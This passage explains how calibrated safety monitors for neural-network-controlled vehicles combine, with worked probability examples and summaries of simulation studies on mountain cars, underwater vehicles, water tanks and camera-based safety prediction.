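Calibrating each monitor is not enough to calibrate the combination. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that the rules of probability can turn calibrated predictions for some events into calibrated predictions for related ones. If two events can't both happen, for instance, adding their predictions gives a calibrated prediction that one or the other will. But if two assumptions may both hold, their separate probabilities only limit the chance that both do to a range, called the Fréchet interval.

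Ruchkin et al. prove upper bounds on the calibration error of the product and of the weighted average for two monitors. The bound for the product shrinks as the monitors' own calibration improves and as their figures vary less. Such a bound requires some form of independence. Suppose each of two monitors always reports 0.5 and its assumption holds half the time, but the two assumptions always hold or fail together. Both monitors are perfectly calibrated and their figures never vary, but the product is 0.25 while the chance that both assumptions hold is 0.5.

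In the simplest case, one monitor and its assumption are independent of the other monitor and its assumption. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the monitors' figures and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the true chances given those figures. The chance that both assumptions hold is then *c*₁*c*₂, and

|*c*₁*c*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂| ≤ |*c*₁ − *m*₁| + |*c*₂ − *m*₂|.

The expected error of the product is therefore at most the sum of the monitors' expected errors. If two monitors have expected errors of 0.03 and 0.05, their product has an expected error of at most 0.08.

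Variance matters if the assumptions are independent but the monitors share information. Suppose each assumption holds half the time, and both monitors read a light that is green when both assumptions hold and off otherwise. When the light is green, each monitor correctly reports 1. When it is off, each assumption holds a third of the time, so each monitor correctly reports 1/3. The product is then 1/9, although the chance that both assumptions hold is zero. The light is off three-quarters of the time, so the expected error is 1/12, or 0.083, even though both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

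That error equals the covariance of the two monitors' figures. The covariance can't exceed the product of the figures' standard deviations, so the error must be small when the figures hardly vary.

The worst-case error of a weighted average of two monitors is at least 0.5, whatever the weights. Suppose one monitor correctly reports almost 0 and the other correctly reports almost 1. The chance that both assumptions hold is almost 0, but an equal-weight average is about 0.5. Giving the low monitor a weight of 0.8 reduces the average to about 0.2, but if the two reports later swap, the average becomes about 0.8. One of the weights must be at least 0.5, and the error is about as large as that weight when its monitor reports almost 1 and the other reports almost 0.

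The same example shows why the study can guarantee that the product is conservative but can't guarantee this for weighted sums in general. If the assumptions are independent and neither monitor overstates the chance that its own assumption holds, the product of their figures can't overstate the chance that both hold. An average can overstate it even when both monitors are exactly right. For figures of 0.02 and 0.99, the average is 0.505, while the sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower bound of 0.01.

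### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top of a steep hill. Neural networks controlled both the car and the underwater vehicle, and the group combined two monitors for each. The table gives the expected calibration error, with neutral calibration, for predicting that both assumptions hold.

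| System | Simulated runs | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,002 | 0.087 | 0.349 |
| Underwater vehicle | 194 | 0.109 | 0.212 |

The average's error was four times as large as the product's for the car and about twice as large for the underwater vehicle. The average was expected to have the larger error because averages are usually too high when every claim has to hold. Its error was below 0.5 for both vehicles, as expected if the monitors seldom disagreed completely.

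An error of about 0.1 is still large if the manager has to tell 0.90 from 0.95. Some of the error for the underwater vehicle may be sampling noise. If the study had taken one figure from each of the 194 runs and spread them evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 19. Even a perfectly calibrated figure of 0.8 would then differ from the observed share by about 0.07 on average. With 2,002 runs, the average difference would be about 0.02. The product's advantage on the car is therefore much better supported than its exact error on the underwater vehicle.

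The combined monitors also outperformed the individual ones, which makes sense, because a monitor for one assumption has no information about the other.

The group then asked how well the figures predicted safety itself. With cautious calibration, the average had a lower expected error than the product on both systems. This result differs from the table because the table uses a different outcome, whether both assumptions hold. A system is safe whenever both assumptions hold and sometimes when one fails, so it is safe more often than both assumptions hold.

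This can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose both assumptions hold in 60 of 100 runs, and the system stays safe in those 60 and in six others. Under neutral calibration, two independent monitors might each output 0.775.

| Calibration | Each monitor | Product | Error for safety | Average | Error for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.775 | 0.115 |
| Cautious | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

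Cautious calibration lowers both monitors' figures, and multiplying them compounds the reduction. The product already underestimated safety, so it becomes much too low. The average overestimated safety, and the caution happens to bring it to about the right level.

This is probably what happened in the experiments. If so, the average did well because two opposite errors cancelled, and they might not cancel on another vehicle or with a different amount of caution. Expected calibration error also treats figures that are too high and too low as equally bad. A monitor that hands over control when the figure drops might work better with the product, despite the product's larger error, because most of that error would come from figures that are too low, which is safer than too high.

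### Fitting the combination to joint data

Ruchkin et al. tried five ways of combining monitors, some of them fitted to records that pair the monitors' figures with whether the assumptions held. They report that these data-driven methods improved performance further. We should expect this, because such records show how often the assumptions fail together, which the product rule has to assume.

Suppose the records contain 100 occasions when both monitors reported about 0.9, and both assumptions held on 86 of them. The product is 0.81 and the average is 0.90, but the observed rate is 0.86. The analyst could build a table of such counts for every pair of figures. With ten bins for each monitor, the table would have 100 cells, and 194 runs would average about two per cell. With five monitors, it would have 100,000 cells.

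To avoid this, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed simpler descriptions of dependence, including correlations, conditional probabilities and copulas. A copula is a function that links separate probabilities into a joint one, often through a single number that measures how strongly they go together. That number takes far less data to estimate than a full table, but it can be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a standard dependence model matched every pair of channels but misjudged all three together.

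Fitting should start from the separate figures, because averaging them first can destroy calibration, as Ranjan and Gneiting showed. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) adds that an analyst who keeps the whole list of scores can still aim for the best calibrated prediction those scores allow. Two monitors could average 0.5 with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.01 and 0.99. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second, but recalibrating the average would give both cases the same figure.

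Joint records are hard to collect because someone has to determine whether each assumption held. A simulator can provide this information, but it may get the dependence between assumptions wrong. If the simulated water is always clear, the fitted method won't account for murky water making several assumptions fail at once. The product doesn't use a dependence estimate from clear water, but it ignores dependence altogether.

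### Water tanks and camera images

Cleaveland and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, later tested a different kind of combination on two simulated water tanks. The tanks drain steadily, and a controller that relies on noisy level sensors can fill at most one at a time from a single water supply. A trial fails if a tank empties or overflows.

Before the trials, a model-checking program calculated the system's chance of staying safe for the next ten time steps from each of 51,005 starting states. The calculation took about 24 hours. During a trial, a filter estimated the probability of each water level from the sensor readings. The monitor multiplied the stored safety chance for each state by the probability of that state and added the results. Like an average weighted by shares of use, this weighted average is sound because the system is in exactly one state at a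 time.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the monitor never overstates safety if three conditions hold. The stored chances must not be too high, the filter's probabilities must be calibrated, and the monitor's figure must add no information about safety once the true state is known. They had estimated the sensor errors from simulations, so they couldn't prove the first condition and checked it indirectly.

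Of 500 trials, 74 failed. The table compares three versions of the monitor. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment received a higher figure than a randomly chosen unsafe one.

| Information used | Expected error | Conservative error | Safe ranked above unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate of the state | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.828 |
| Probabilities of all states | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.867 |
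| True state (for comparison) | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.870 |

Keeping all the probabilities instead of a single best estimate cut the expected error to about a sixth. These errors are far smaller than those in the 2021 study, but the systems and predictions differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer method is better.

The results are weakest where safety was in doubt. Cleaveland and colleagues plotted only bins with at least 50 figures, to avoid unreliable percentages. They describe the single-estimate monitor as cautious in all its bins, but its conservative error is 0.0082, and it would be zero if no bin were overconfident. The overconfident bins are presumably among the sparse ones left out of the plots. There are also fewer independent cases than figures, because figures from neighbouring moments of one trial mostly cover the same events.

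In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) predict safety from camera images, without a list of assumptions. They used a simulated racing car, which had to stay on the track, and a cart that had to keep a pole nearly upright. In their simplest design, one neural network predicts safety from the images. Other designs first forecast future images and then judge whether those look safe. The researchers expected the forecasts to help over long periods, but the designs that used them got worse faster as the period grew. Splitting a prediction into parts can therefore add errors that a direct prediction avoids.

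They also calculate a margin for the calibration error. They sort predictions into bins of equal size, draw many random samples from each bin and calculate each sample's calibration error. The margin is a high percentile of those errors, chosen so that it should cover a new sample's error 95% of the time. The average margin was 0.022 for the racing car and 0.0041 for the cart. A figure of 0.90 with a margin of 0.022 means that the average chance of safety for similar cases should lie between 0.878 and 0.922.

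The margin holds only for new cases drawn from the same data. Mao and colleagues also rebalanced their training and test data so that half the cases were unsafe. Rebalancing helps a network learn to recognize unsafe cases, but it changes what the figures mean. If only one moment in 1,000 is unsafe in real use, a figure of 0.5 calibrated on balanced data means the real chance of safety is about 0.999. A manager who used the uncorrected figure would get constant false alarms.

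### A new environment

Calibration can also fail when the vehicle moves to a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, account for this possibility in their safety guarantee. From test runs, they build a model in which each step has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. A verification tool then finds the lowest probability of safety that those ranges allow. They then use data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the vehicle's behaviour there also falls within the ranges.

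The result has two levels. For example, there may be a 95% probability that the new environment fits the model and, if it does, at least a 98% chance that a run is safe. The manager can multiply these to get an overall chance of safety of at least 93.1%, which holds even if every run in an environment that doesn't fit is unsafe. Widening the model's ranges makes the environment more likely to fit but lowers the chance of safety that the tool can guarantee, so the manager can't improve both figures just by adjusting the model.

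Peper and colleagues tested the method on an invented route-following task and on a mountain car with a camera, and report that it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. The 95% figure also depends on what the analyst believed about the new environment before collecting data there, and those beliefs matter most when there is little data.

### When failures are rare

All these tests used simulation. Mao and colleagues chose it partly because researchers need many examples of safety violations, which are rare in real-world data. A more reliable system produces fewer violations, so its figures are harder to check.

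Suppose a monitor reports 0.99 on 50 separate runs and all 50 are safe. If 0.99 is correct, the chance of that result is about 61%. If the true chance of safety on each run is only 0.97, it is still about 22%. The 50 runs therefore provide little evidence about whether the chance of failure is 1% or 3%. To support a figure of 0.999 at 95% confidence, the manager needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, more than either experiment in the 2021 study had in total.

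Expected calibration error is also a poor measure at this level. A monitor that reports 0.9999 when the true chance is 0.999 has an error of only 0.0009, but it understates the risk by a factor of ten.

A better check is to compare the number of failures with the number the confidence figures predict. If the vehicle works 10,000 shifts with a doubt of 0.001 each, the doubts add up to ten expected failures. If the shifts are independent and the figures are correct, the count would fall between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time, so 30 failures would be strong evidence that the confidence figures are too high. This check covers only the total, so the figures could still be too high at night and too low by day.

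The manager can start checking the combined figure without waiting for accidents. Assumptions usually fail more often than systems do, so a few hundred runs may be enough to check whether the monitors predict those failures. If the monitors don't predict them, the combined figure is no longer justified, even if nobody has been hurt. The manager still needs evidence that the list of assumptions is complete, even if the monitors do predict the failures.

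Once a low figure makes the vehicle stop, the records no longer show what would have happened if it had kept going. If the vehicle stops safely at 0.60, the monitor may have prevented an accident or raised a false alarm. The manager can avoid this problem by first recording the figures without acting on them, in simulation or in an area without people, and setting the threshold from those records. The calibration has to use different runs from the final check, because a curve fitted to a set of outcomes usually matches those outcomes better than new ones.

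The 2021 study combined only two monitors, while the warehouse vehicle has five controllers. If each had a calibrated monitor with an expected error of 0.03, and the five were independent, the product's expected error would be at most 0.15. The actual error might be much smaller, but the manager would need runs of the whole vehicle to find out.
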